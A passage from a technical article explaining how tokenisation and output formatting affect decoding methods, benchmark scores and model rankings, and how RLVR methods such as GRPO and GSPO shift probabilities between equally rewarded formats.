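The method used α = 4 and ten repetitions for each block of 192 tokens, so it generated almost nine times as many tokens as usual on MATH-500. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy was 49.6 percent with plain sampling, 69.0 percent at a low temperature and 74.8 percent with the method. A version of the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 78.5 percent. Lowering the temperature alone therefore achieved most of the method's gain over plain sampling.

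Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Sample Where You Struggle* that the power distribution differs from the model's own mainly at a few high-entropy positions, and they save computation by concentrating on those positions. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports accuracy similar to that of Karan and Du's method at 7 to 40 times the speed.

The gains don't appear in every test. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested the original method with Qwen3-4B-Base on 90 problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. The model solved 10.0 percent of them with this method, the same as with standard sampling at temperature 0.6 and slightly less than with greedy decoding. The method also raised the share of responses without a final answer from 12.2 to 22.4 percent, and the share that ended in repetition from 6.7 to 13.1 percent.

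### Forcing a format

Software that reads a model's output often needs it in a fixed format, such as valid code. Constrained decoding guarantees this by checking every possible next token and setting its probability to zero if no valid output could follow. It then rescales the remaining probabilities and samples as usual.

Masking has the same weakness as the local method for avoiding non-canonical tokens, since it chooses each token without accounting for the total probability of the valid continuations. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives an example with strings of five binary digits. The rule allows every string that starts with 1, but the only valid string that starts with 0 is 00000. If the model assigns equal probability to all strings, each of the 17 valid ones should have probability 1/17. But both first digits are allowed, so the model starts with 0 half the time, and the mask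 then forces four more zeros, which gives 00000 a probability of 1/2.

*AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows the same thing happening in code. The model has to choose a function from the programming library PyTorch 2.0 to calculate the rank of a matrix. Its first choice is `matrix_rank`, an old name that no longer works, and its second is the correct `linalg.matrix_rank`.

| Function | Valid | Without mask (%) | With mask (%) |
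|---|---|---|---|
| `matrix_rank` | No | 57.44 | 0 |
| `linalg.matrix_rank` | Yes | 19.21 | 20.12 |
| `matrix_power` | Yes | 0.20 | 57.70 |

The mask allows "matrix" because some valid names start with it. After "matrix_", the model gives "rank" a probability of 99.59 percent, but the mask blocks it and leaves "power" as the best remaining option. The output is valid code that does the wrong calculation.

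Masks can also force a model to use unusual tokens. A grammar divides text into units such as quotation marks and variable names, but a model's token may cover several units or only part of one. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) calls this token misalignment. For instance, GPT-2 has a single token for a full stop and a closing quotation mark. A checker that rejects tokens spanning two units would make the model write the marks as separate tokens, which is a non-canonical encoding. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) found that such misalignment can significantly reduce accuracy.

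One correction is grammar-aligned decoding, which Park and colleagues developed to keep the model's original odds between valid outputs. Their algorithm, ASAp, samples repeatedly to estimate how much of the probability after each prefix leads to valid text. It starts with an estimate of 100% and lowers it whenever a sample reaches a dead end. According to *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026), grammar-aligned decoding removes the distortion in the long run.

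AdapTrack uses similar estimates but can also change tokens it has already chosen. In the PyTorch example, when it finds that "rank" is invalid, it lowers the probability of "matrix" from 60.46 to 0.55 percent. It therefore keeps "matrix" with a probability of about 0.9 percent, and otherwise returns to the start and picks another token.

The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5 Coder 7B with greedy decoding. In the first two tests, the model had to name a TensorFlow function whose name became longer in a newer version of the library.

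| Test | No mask (%) | Mask (%) | AdapTrack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow, artificial prompts | 7.2 | 18.4 | 54.9 |
| TensorFlow, code from GitHub | 21.7 | 35.6 | 49.3 |
| HumanEval in TypeScript | 65.4 | 64.2 | 69.2 |

Li and colleagues designed the first test to provoke the problem, so the smaller gain on HumanEval is probably a better guide to ordinary programming. The mask slightly lowered the HumanEval score, and Li and colleagues attribute such losses to limitations of the checker.

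Even a perfect correction only restores the model's odds within the required format, so two format rules can favour different answers without either distorting the model's probabilities. In the earlier example with B and C, a rule that allows only letters with a leading space favours C by 0.34 to 0.30, while one that allows only bare letters favours B by five to one.

### Counting votes and measuring agreement

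Another way to use a model is to sample several responses and take the most common final answer. Format differences can split the vote for a single answer. Suppose ten responses to a problem give "1002" four times, "1251" three times, "1,251" twice and "1251." once. Counting exact strings selects 1002, although six of the ten responses give 1251 in some format.

The software therefore has to normalise the answers before counting them. In their training runs, Wang and colleagues stripped trailing full stops, accepted answer labels in bold and removed the boxes that often surround mathematical answers. The rules need care, because removing every comma would turn the pair "1,2" into the number 12.

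Normalising the answers doesn't undo the effect that a response's opening has on its reasoning. Without a forced opening, Olmo-3-7B needed a vote over nine responses to match the accuracy of a single response forced to begin with two line breaks and "Okay", and the vote used 6.7 times as many tokens.

For answers in full sentences, simple rules for punctuation and numbers aren't enough. Semantic entropy deals with this by grouping responses by meaning and measuring how evenly the probability is spread over the groups:

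H = −Σ P(m) log P(m), over all meanings m

Here P(m) is the total probability of the completions that mean m, which can be estimated from the share of samples in each group. A common way to group samples is to have another model judge whether two answers imply each other. In the vote above, using natural logarithms, the entropy is 1.28 if all four strings count separately and 0.67 if the three versions of 1251 count as one. The higher figure includes both uncertainty about the answer and uncertainty about how to write it.

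Wang and colleagues used the entropy of extracted final answers to choose their forced openings without an answer key. For Olmo-3-7B, the opening chosen this way was within 1.1 points of the most accurate of 500 candidates. But low entropy only means that the responses agree. For Llama-3.1-8B, the opening with the lowest entropy was the end-of-text token, which gave an accuracy of 0.3 percent.

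## How formatting changes scores and rankings

A benchmark reduces a model's answers to a score, and developers use these scores to rank models and choose training data. On multiple-choice questions, the scoring software often reads the answer from the model's probabilities instead of having the model write one. A space or punctuation mark that shifts those probabilities can change the score, even if the model would have written the same answer.

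### Scoring letters and scoring whole answers

In letter scoring, the prompt lists the options as A, B, C and D and ends with "Answer:". The software runs the model once, looks up the next-token probability of each letter and takes the most likely letter as the answer, ignoring all other tokens.

In whole-answer scoring, the prompt contains the question but not the options. The software appends each option to the prompt in turn and adds up the log-probabilities of the option's tokens. The option with the highest total counts as the answer. This takes at most one run per option, because the model computes a next-token distribution for every position in its input at once. A hybrid method lists the options in the prompt without letters and then scores the full text of each.

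Biderman and colleagues compared the first two methods on the harder half of the ARC science questions:

| Model | Whole answers (%) | Letters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 38.0 | 26.6 |
| Falcon-7B | 40.2 | 25.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 43.5 | 42.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.1 | 72.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 56.7 | 81.3 |

Guessing would give about 25 percent, so letter scoring makes GPT-NeoX and Falcon look as if they know almost nothing. Whole-answer scoring shows that they know something, but they probably can't connect an answer to its letter. The two strongest models score much higher with letter scoring. Published scores are hard to compare because developers don't always report which method they used.

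The choice between scoring whole answers and scoring letters can also affect which training data a developer picks. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six small Norwegian models that differed only in their training text. One set-up scored whole answers and the other scored letters, and their rankings were largely reversed, with 12 of the 15 possible pairs in the opposite order (a rank correlation of −0.6). The set-ups also differed in how they measured success and averaged the tasks, so the scoring method may not be the main cause. Across the paper's wider tests, whole-answer scoring worked better for small models, and letter scoring became more competitive as models grew.

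### Raw, per-token and per-byte scores

Evaluators often correct whole-answer scores for length by dividing them by the number of tokens or bytes in the answer. The raw, per-token and per-byte scores can each rank a different answer first.

Suppose the question is "Which gas do plants take from the air to make sugar?" The byte counts below are real and include the leading space, but the token counts and log-probabilities are invented.

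| Answer | Tokens | Bytes | Raw score | Per token | Per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ␣oxygen | 1 | 7 | **−2.80** | −2.80 | −0.400 |
| ␣carbon␣dioxide | 2 | 15 | −3.60 | −1.80 | **−0.240** |
| ␣phosgene | 3 | 9 | −4.80 | **−1.60** | −0.533 |

Oxygen has the best raw score, phosgene (a poison gas) has the best per-token score, and the right answer has the best per-byte score. Phosgene does well per token because the tokeniser splits this rare word into "␣ph", "os" and "gene". The first piece is unlikely, but the last is almost certain after the other two, which improves the average. The per-byte score is right here only because of the numbers I chose, and other numbers would favour another method.

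Now suppose a second model gives each answer the same total probability, but its tokeniser splits "phosgene" into two pieces. The per-token score for phosgene falls to −2.40 and carbon dioxide wins, so only one of the two models gets the question right. This is why the research group EleutherAI leaves the per-token score out of its Language Model Evaluation Harness, or lm-eval, a widely used evaluation program. As EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* explains, lm-eval reports the raw and per-byte scores, which don't depend on how the tokeniser splits the text. OpenAI used the per-token score for most tasks when it evaluated GPT-3.

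*Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias* found that dividing by length frequently replaces a bias towards short answers with a bias towards long ones. This fits the earlier point that many tokens are nearly certain, since a long answer with a predictable ending can get a good average even if its beginning was unlikely. The paper proposes a score that calculates how probable each option is, starting from an explicit assumption about typical answer length.

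*Under the Influence* (2026) found the same problem when testing grammar with pairs of sentences, one correct and one incorrect. Its tokeniser splits "himself" into two tokens but keeps each of the other reflexive pronouns as one, so too many of the pairs containing "himself" passed on raw score. The paper argues that length normalisation only replaces this bias with one that depends on the tokeniser. One alternative is to compare probabilities only at the point where the two sentences diverge.

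### The space before the answer letter

Letter scoring avoids the length problem, but the evaluator has to decide where to put the space after "Answer:". The space can go at the end of the prompt, so that the software compares "A", "B", "C" and "D", or with the letter, so that it compares "␣A", "␣B", "␣C" and "␣D". A prompt that ends in a space has the boundary problem described earlier.

If a prompt ends in a space, lm-eval moves the space to the start of each answer before encoding. Its built-in tasks also avoid trailing spaces. Biderman and colleagues say that this gets most of the benefit of token healing, though the software still encodes the prompt and the answer separately, which isn't always safe. *Mind the Gap* found that published papers differ on whether the space goes with the prompt or the answer, and that Lighteval, a similar program from Hugging Face, was inconsistent across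 datasets.

The paper tested both conventions on 15 open models. On MMLU's 14,042 questions, tokenising the space together with the answer letter raised every model's accuracy, by 0.1 to 2.5 percentage points, and the gain was statistically significant for 13 models. The table shows some of the results. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, after sorting the answers into ten groups by confidence.

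| Model | Accuracy, space in prompt (%) | Accuracy, space with letter (%) | Calibration error, space in prompt | Calibration error, space with letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 82.3 | 82.6 | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81.9 | 83.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 72.8 | 74.6 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5 | 63.9 | 2.6 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.3 | 58.0 | 7.4 | 1.7 |

The top two models swap places depending on where the evaluator puts the space. Calibration improved for 12 of the 15 models.

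Five other datasets showed the same pattern. Most gains were a few points or less. The largest change was for Qwen 2.5 72B, which rose from 63.3 to 75.0 percent on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that many people get wrong. (The paper's text attributes this gain to the HellaSwag dataset, but the full results list it under TruthfulQA.)

These changes are small compared with the collapse that a single space caused in the proverb example. The space makes all four letters less likely, but letter scoring only compares them with one another, so most of the drop in probability doesn't affect the score.

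The encoder would normally produce a spaced letter after "Answer:", and this seems to matter more than whether the model can copy its answer exactly from the list of options. Exact copying was a reasonable argument for putting the space in the prompt, since the list contains the bare tokens "A", "B", "C" and "D". But when the researchers also put a space before each letter in the list, the spaced answers still scored higher, by 63.3 to 61.9 percent for Llama 3.1 8B.

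The text is the same under both conventions, since "Answer: B" has one space either way. Only the tokens differ, and one of the two encodings is non-canonical. With numbered options, the tokens are also the same, because Llama 3.1's encoder always separates a space from a digit, and accuracy was 62.2 percent under both conventions. The identical text and this check make the study unusually good evidence of a tokenisation effect.

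The effect on accuracy nearly disappeared when Llama 3.1 8B, the only model tested this way, reasoned step by step before answering. It scored 69.6 percent with the space in the prompt and 70.1 percent with the space attached to the letter, which wasn't a significant difference. Calibration error still fell from 6.4 to 3.8. By the end, the reasoning has usually determined the answer, so a small shift in the odds between letters rarely changes which letter is most likely. Including five solved examples in the prompt helped much less, leaving a gap of 1.9 points.

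### Changing the separator between examples

Scores vary much more when the text of the prompt changes too. Sclar and colleagues showed this in 2023 with FormatSpread, a method that tries many plausible formats for the same task and reports the range of scores. *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which studies a much narrower change, says they found differences of up to 76 points on some tasks.

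Evaluators often put a few solved examples before the question, usually separated by line breaks. Su and colleagues tried 30 different characters as the separator, including the line break, and changed nothing else. The table shows the gap in percentage points between each model's scores with its best and worst separators. CommonsenseQA is a set of everyday reasoning questions.

| Model (all instruction-tuned) | MMLU | ARC, harder half | CommonsenseQA |
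|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.3 | 5.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.1 | 2.6 | 40.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 23.5 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.4 | 10.5 | 16.4 |

The abstract reports a variation of ±23 percent on MMLU, but the gaps for these models range from 16 to 29 points. Su and colleagues could make any model in their ranking come first by choosing the separator. Larger models weren't reliably more stable, as the two Llama models show.

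I think these figures overstate how much formatting would matter in a careful evaluation. The researchers put the examples and the question into a single chat message, and they say this simple set-up wasn't meant to get the best scores. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored only 52.0 percent on MMLU with its best separator, while *Mind the Gap* measured 67 to 69 percent for the same model without any examples. A model that already handles a prompt's layout poorly may be unusually sensitive to changes in it.

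Su and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on ordinary instruction data and on a version with randomly varied separators. They report that the random separators didn't help. But after ordinary fine-tuning, the model's MMLU scores ranged only from 57.0 to 58.1 percent across all 30 separators, so there was hardly any sensitivity left to remove. The paper gives no scores for this model before fine-tuning, so it isn't clear whether the training or something else in the set-up made the scores so stable.

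Another fix was to name the separator at the start of the prompt. This raised the average score by 1.5 to 27.9 points in every case tested. On MMLU, Qwen's average rose from 49.7 to 63.9 percent. It is less clear that this makes models robust, because the gap between the best and worst separators didn't always shrink. On CommonsenseQA, the gap fell from 40 to 18 points for the larger Llama model but rose from 29 to 46 for the smaller one. The smaller model improved a lot with most separators but only a little with an underscore.

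Su and colleagues also recommend a line break or an exclamation mark, which did best overall. The line break made up 67 percent of the separators in a public fine-tuning dataset that they examined. Familiarity can't fully explain the results, though, because the exclamation mark had no measurable share.

To look for a mechanism, they used a task in which the model must find a key in a list and return the value next to it. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy ranged from 0 to 95 percent depending on the separator. They also measured the correct key's influence on the output using feature ablation, which removes part of the input and measures how much the output changes. The resulting score, which they call attention, was 25 percent higher with line breaks than with spaces. We would expect this if the model was answering correctly more often, so it doesn't tell us much about why the line break helped.

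### Is the model sensitive, or the scoring?

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how evaluators score answers. Scoring software marks a correct answer wrong if it doesn't recognise the answer's form, and changing the prompt can change how often this happens.

They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. GPT-4o wrote the templates by paraphrasing the original prompts, so they differed in wording, layout and details such as whether the options had letters or numbers. The researchers scored the answers in two ways. The conventional method used answer probabilities for multiple-choice questions and fixed extraction rules for most of the others. In the second method, another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged whether each written response meant the same as the correct answer.

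With conventional scoring, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on ARC ranged from 25 to 90 percent across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. Guessing would give 25 percent, the same as the lowest score. It seems unlikely that a paraphrase reduced the model to guessing on science questions, and a scoring failure is a much better explanation.

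Model rankings also became more stable. The table shows the average rank correlation between templates, where 1 means every template ranks the models in the same order. The last column comes from a separate check, in which people marked one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates.

| Benchmark | Conventional scoring | Judge | Questions with the same verdict under every template (%) |
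|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, harder half | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80 |
| GPQA Diamond (hard science) | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52 |
| NarrativeQA (long stories) | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66 |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68 |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | not available | 0.81 | 88 |

The correlations in the first four rows are fairly rough because they compare only four models. On MATH, the conventional method already used software that recognises equivalent mathematical expressions, and it was as stable as the judge, so good extraction rules can solve the problem without a second model. Using GPT-4o-mini as the judge on ARC barely changed the results.

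I find the main argument convincing, but on multiple-choice questions the comparison changes both how answers are marked and how they are produced. Conventional scoring uses the probabilities of fixed options, while the judge assesses a response the model has written. Some of the added stability may come from letting the model write.

Hua and colleagues say that templates had minimal impact on correctness, but in the human check the verdict still changed under at least one template for 27 percent of the questions across all six benchmarks. Some of these changes cancel out, so average accuracy can stay almost constant even though someone who asks a question once may get a right or wrong answer depending on the template.

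### Measuring accuracy and readability separately

In *Format Sensitivity Index*, Mehta (2026) tested the objection more directly by recording whether each answer was correct and whether the software could read it. Four instruction-tuned models answered 200 questions from each of seven benchmarks, five times under each of five sets of formatting instructions, giving 140,000 responses. The five formats were a plain answer, a JSON object (a common data format), labelled fields, labelled fields between special markers, and some reasoning followed by an answer.

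The Format Sensitivity Index is the gap in accuracy between the best and worst of the five formats. A second index measures the same gap for parseability, the share of responses from which the software could extract an answer. The table gives both in percentage points, averaged over the seven benchmarks.

| Model | Gap in accuracy | Gap in parseability |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 76.3 | 96.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55.4 | 74.3 |
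| Mistral 7B | 22.1 | 28.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 2.4 | 0.3 |

The models with big swings in accuracy are the ones whose answers the software often couldn't read. When Phi-4 had to return JSON, it began 85.3 percent of its responses with a code-block marker, although the instructions prohibited such markup. The software could read only 2.8 percent of Phi-4's JSON responses, and the model's accuracy in this format was 0.7 percent.

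Mehta also found, in a regression that allowed for differences between models, benchmarks and formats, that a 10-point rise in parseability was associated with a rise of about 8 points in accuracy. Some relationship is inevitable because the software marks every unreadable answer wrong. We would expect a rise of about this size if roughly 80 percent of the newly readable answers were correct and the format had no other effect.

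So the study mostly supports Hua and colleagues. It may even exaggerate the parsing problem, because it cut off every response after 24 tokens. When a model had to write out its reasoning first, some of its responses probably ended before they reached an answer.

Nearly all of Qwen's answers were readable in every format, so it is the most useful case for seeing what else the format affects. Its accuracy still varied by 2.4 points on average. Some of this is chance, because noise alone would produce a gap between the highest and lowest of five scores. Any direct effect of these formats on Qwen's answers must have been small.

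Unreadable answers still cause problems in practice, because a program that needs valid JSON can't use a correct answer in the wrong format. But the remedy is to constrain the output or improve the parser, and a low score caused by formatting shouldn't count as evidence that the model doesn't know the answer.

### Effects that remain when the marking is lenient

Asking for a particular format can make the answers themselves worse. *The Format Tax* (2026) tested six open models on three reasoning benchmarks, with and without asking for JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. Accuracy fell from 61.5 percent when the models could answer freely to 57.3 percent when they had to use one of these formats. Constrained decoding raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7 to 92.2 percent, but accuracy fell slightly further, to 55.7 percent. Parsing failures can't explain this loss, because a correct answer counted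 even if its format was wrong. These requests change much more than a space or a line break, though, and the models ran with their separate thinking mode off.

The effect of line breaks on Olmo-3-7B would probably survive too, because they affected whether the model worked through the problem at all.

Nobody has repeated the separator experiments with a judge, so it is harder to predict how the results would change. The closest test is Su and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4o, which had to write its answers because OpenAI's service didn't provide the probabilities they needed. Its MMLU accuracy ranged from 33.0 percent with a question mark as the separator to 78.6 percent with an at sign. But a program still extracted the answer letters, and the researchers had to write new extraction rules after the standard ones failed. Without the question mark and the colon, the range would also be about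 18 points instead of 46. I expect a judge would reduce it further, but I don't know by how much.

### Which effects come from tokenisation

Most of these experiments can't separate tokenisation from other causes, because changing the separator or template changes the text itself as well as its tokens. Under some splitting rules, a new separator could also merge with the first word of the next example into one token, but Su and colleagues didn't look at the tokens. Neither Hua and colleagues nor Mehta tested tokenisation as a cause.

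In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) tested seven models that answer questions about images, using 48 combinations of option labels and punctuation. Some tokenisers encode "(A)" as "(A" plus ")", so the letter never appears as its own token in the list of options. The researchers compared each model's accuracy on formats with and without this merging.

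| Model | Change in accuracy when labels merge (points) |
|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | −43.4 |
| LLaVA-OV | −30.6 |
| Qwen2-VL | −18.3 |
| Phi-3.5 | −5.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | +0.9 |
| Phi-4 | +4.2 |

Accuracy varied least in the seventh model, Gemma 3, whose tokeniser kept the labels separate in every format tested. In the four models that did worse with merged labels, the input vector for "(A" was not very similar to the vector for "A". The two vectors were much more similar in Phi-4, which could explain why merging didn't reduce its accuracy. But merging didn't reduce Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy either, even though its vectors were not similar.

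This is good evidence that tokenisation contributes, but it doesn't isolate the effect of tokenisation as well as the answer-space study does. The formats that cause merging also look different, and a model might do worse with brackets for some other reason. Rosenthal and colleagues found that the choice of label mattered even when tokenisation couldn't be responsible. Every label in that test was a single token, yet in two models the names of Greek letters worked better than ordinary numbers.

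## What reinforcement learning does to equally good formats

In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program marks the model's answers right or wrong, as in a benchmark, but training then uses those marks to change the model's probabilities. If the program accepts an answer in two formats, both formats earn the same reward, yet the model often uses only one of them by the end of training.

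### One reward, many token updates

Training tries to raise the expected reward, J = Σ π(y | x) r(y). The sum runs over all completions y of the prompt x, and r(y) is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The derivative of a probability is the probability times the derivative of its logarithm, so

∇J = Σ π(y | x) r(y) ∇log π(y | x)

This is an average over the model's own completions, so the software can estimate it by sampling. A completion's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, which gives the policy gradient in token terms:

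∇J = average over sampled y of A(y) × [∇log p(y₁ | x) + ∇log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + …]

A(y) is the advantage, the completion's reward minus the average reward for the prompt. Subtracting the average reduces noise without changing the expected gradient.

The reward is assigned to the whole completion. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes how the same number then multiplies the log-probability of every token. A line break or a closing bracket therefore gets the same multiplier as the digits of the answer. A space inside a word's token has no separate update, so its probability rises or falls with the word's. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *R3L*, object that using the same multiplier throughout also penalises correct early steps when the mistake comes late.

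At each position, the gradient on the logits is the same as in ordinary training, multiplied by the advantage. In the earlier example, "␣B" has probability 0.30 after "Answer:", the bare "B" has 0.05 and "␣C" has 0.34. If the model samples "␣B" and gets an advantage of 1, the gradient is +0.70 for "␣B", −0.05 for "B" and −0.34 for "␣C". A positive advantage raises the logit of the bare "B" only when the model samples that token, which happens one time in twenty.

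A token with probability 0.999 has a gradient of only 0.001 on its own logit, so training barely changes the probabilities of predictable tokens. Probabilities change most where several tokens were plausible, which can include the choice between one line break and two.

### Advantages within a group

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which estimates the average reward by sampling a group of completions for the same prompt. The advantage of completion i is

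Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

With right-or-wrong rewards and a fraction q of the group correct, the group-normalised advantage is √((1 − q)/q) for a correct completion and −√(q/(1 − q)) for a wrong one. If six of eight completions are correct, each correct one gets 0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. If all eight are correct, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to learning.

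All six correct completions get the same advantage of 0.58, whatever their format. But if four of them use one format and two use another, training reinforces the first format twice as often.

### Variants with more tokens

The weight a longer variant gets depends on how the software averages over tokens. Suppose two correct completions contain the same working, but one takes 10 tokens and the other takes 20 because it uses more line breaks and punctuation. The table compares their weights when both have the same advantage A.

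| Method | Weight of each token | Short to long, per token | Short to long, in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No length normalisation | A | 1:1 | 1:2 |
| Original GRPO | A / tokens in the completion | 2:1 | 1:1 |
| Token-level GRPO | A / tokens in the group | 1:1 | 1:2 |
| GSPO | about A / tokens in the completion | 2:1 | 1:1 |

The per-token weight matters most when formats compete, because they separate at a single token. If one correct variant is half as long as the other, original GRPO and GSPO push that token twice as hard in the shorter one, and so favour it. Among wrong answers, they favour longer completions by penalising each token less. An extra line break changes the weights by only about 0.1 percent in a 1,000-token completion, but halves them in a one-token answer. *OR Else* (2026) credits the work on Dr. GRPO, a revised method, with identifying a bias in GRPO that can make responses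 longer. According to *PrAg-PO* (2026), most reinforcement-learning libraries have adopted the token-level version.

GSPO is the Qwen team's Group Sequence Policy Optimization. It differs from GRPO mainly in its importance ratio, a correction that training needs because the software often makes several updates from one batch of samples. After the first update, the policy is no longer quite the one that produced them. GRPO corrects each token separately, by the ratio

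ρₜ = new probability of token t / old probability of token t

It also clips the ratio, usually to between 0.8 and 1.2, so that a token whose probability has already moved that far in the rewarded direction adds nothing more to the gradient. An alternative is to correct for the whole completion by multiplying the ratios of all its tokens. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that this product is unbiased but varies much more than the single-token ratio, which is biased. For example, if 100 tokens each become 1 percent more likely, the product is 2.7.

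GSPO instead takes the geometric mean, s = (ρ₁ × ρ₂ × … × ρ_T)^(1/T), which is 1.01 in the example, and clips whole completions. Zheng and colleagues argue in the GSPO paper that without this normalisation, a few tokens could change the ratio dramatically, and completions of different lengths would need different clipping ranges. The normalised ratio is still a biased correction for the whole sequence. *HISPO* (2026) derives GSPO's gradient, in which the gradient of every token's log-probability is multiplied by the same factor, s × A / T.

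GRPO and GSPO respond differently to a change in one formatting token. Suppose only a line break's probability has changed, rising from 0.30 to 0.39, a ratio of 1.3. GRPO stops pushing up the line break but continues to train the other tokens. GSPO's ratio for the whole completion is 1.0026 if it has 100 tokens and 1.00026 if it has 1,000. With the upper limit of 1.0004 that Shi and colleagues took from the original GSPO implementation, GSPO excludes the entire shorter completion from the update but keeps the longer one.

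### Why the commoner format gains

In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) worked out what happens when a policy chooses among outcomes, each with its own logit in a softmax. The derivative of the expected reward with respect to outcome i's logit is pᵢaᵢ, where aᵢ is its reward minus the average reward. The factor pᵢ is there because the policy samples the outcome that often. With very small steps along the gradient, the log-ratio of two outcomes therefore changes at the rate

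d/dt log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

If the two outcomes earn the same reward, their advantages are equal, and the more probable one gains.

Suppose a model gives a correct answer in format X with probability 0.6, the same answer in format Y with probability 0.3, and a wrong answer with probability 0.1. If correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong answers earn 0, the average reward is 0.9, so both correct formats have an advantage of 0.1. The policy gradient for X's logit is still larger than the gradient for Y's, by 0.6 × 0.1 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, so training favours X.

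Sinha and colleagues conclude that the ratio grows exponentially until one outcome has all the probability. But their argument doesn't allow for the advantages shrinking as accuracy improves. When the only wrong outcome has probability w, the advantage of each correct format is also w, and the rate is w × (p_X − p_Y). The table follows the equation forward from the starting point above. (The sum of the logits and the difference exp(−z_Y) − exp(−z_X) both stay constant, which makes the path easy to calculate.)

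| Accuracy (%) | Format X | Format Y | X to Y | Rate | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 2.0 | 0.030 | 0 |
| 95 | 0.669 | 0.281 | 2.4 | 0.019 | 7 |
| 99 | 0.791 | 0.199 | 4.0 | 0.006 | 58 |
| 99.9 | 0.910 | 0.089 | 10.2 | 0.0008 | 564 |

By time 564, the ratio has grown about fivefold, whereas a constant rate of 0.03 would have made it grow more than 20-million-fold. In the long run, the ratio increases roughly with the square root of time, so in theory the model still ends up with a single format, but this may take far longer than anyone trains a model.

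GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes how fast the policy moves but not the path it takes. At 99 percent accuracy it turns an advantage of 0.01 into one of about 0.10, so the more common format keeps gaining for longer. In practice, groups are finite, and at that accuracy a group of eight is entirely correct 92 percent of the time and contributes nothing. Real training also covers many prompts at once, so prompts that the model still gets wrong can keep shifting its general preference for a format, including on prompts it has already mastered.

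### When the format comes before the answer

The equation applies to a choice among single tokens, such as "␣B", "B" and "␣C". In a longer completion, an autoregressive model often chooses the format many tokens before the answer, and it uses a separate softmax for each choice.

Suppose the model starts with one line break two-thirds of the time and with two line breaks otherwise, and is right 90 percent of the time in both cases. The average advantage is then zero for both openings. Correct completions raise the probability of their opening token and wrong ones lower it, and these effects cancel in expectation.

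The more common opening can still gain share, but more slowly. The model gets twice as much practice with it during training, so its accuracy after that opening may rise faster. Once that accuracy is higher, training starts to raise the probability of the opening token. The effect depends on how much practice in one format improves accuracy in the other. If all the improvement carried over, the formats would stay equally accurate and only sampling noise would change their shares.

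Noise alone can eliminate a rare format, because the model can't learn from a completion it never samples. A format used in 1 percent of completions appears in only about 15 percent of groups of 16. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) proves under idealised assumptions that a solution's expected contribution to the gradient approaches zero as the solution becomes rare, which makes its loss hard to reverse.

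They also tested whether training narrows a model's choice among correct answers. Their benchmark, ModeBench, contains problems with several correct solutions, such as colouring a graph, and a program that identifies which one the model found. They measured the chance that two correct responses to the same problem used different solutions. After they trained Qwen2.5-3B with three methods on five kinds of problem, this chance had fallen in 14 of 15 comparisons. Of 128 Python problems, the number that the model solved in more than one way fell from 73 before training to as few as 22 after Dr. GRPO. ModeBench compares different solutions rather than format variants, but correct solutions, like equally good formats, receive the same reward.

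Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each outcome's reward by its frequency in the group. This cancels the factor pᵢ and pushes equally rewarded outcomes towards equal shares. On a task with several valid causal graphs, a model trained this way could find 43.9 percent of them, compared with 16.0 percent for a model trained with GRPO. For format variants, the result would depend on what counts as an outcome. If "1251" and "1,251" counted as two outcomes, training would push the model to use each half the time, which would not be useful.

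### What a KL penalty preserves

Many developers add a KL penalty, which charges the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. The objective becomes the expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference. Its optimum has a simple form, which *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

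Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. If two completions earn the same reward, the exponential cancels from their ratio:

π*(y₁ | x) / π*(y₂ | x) = π_ref(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)

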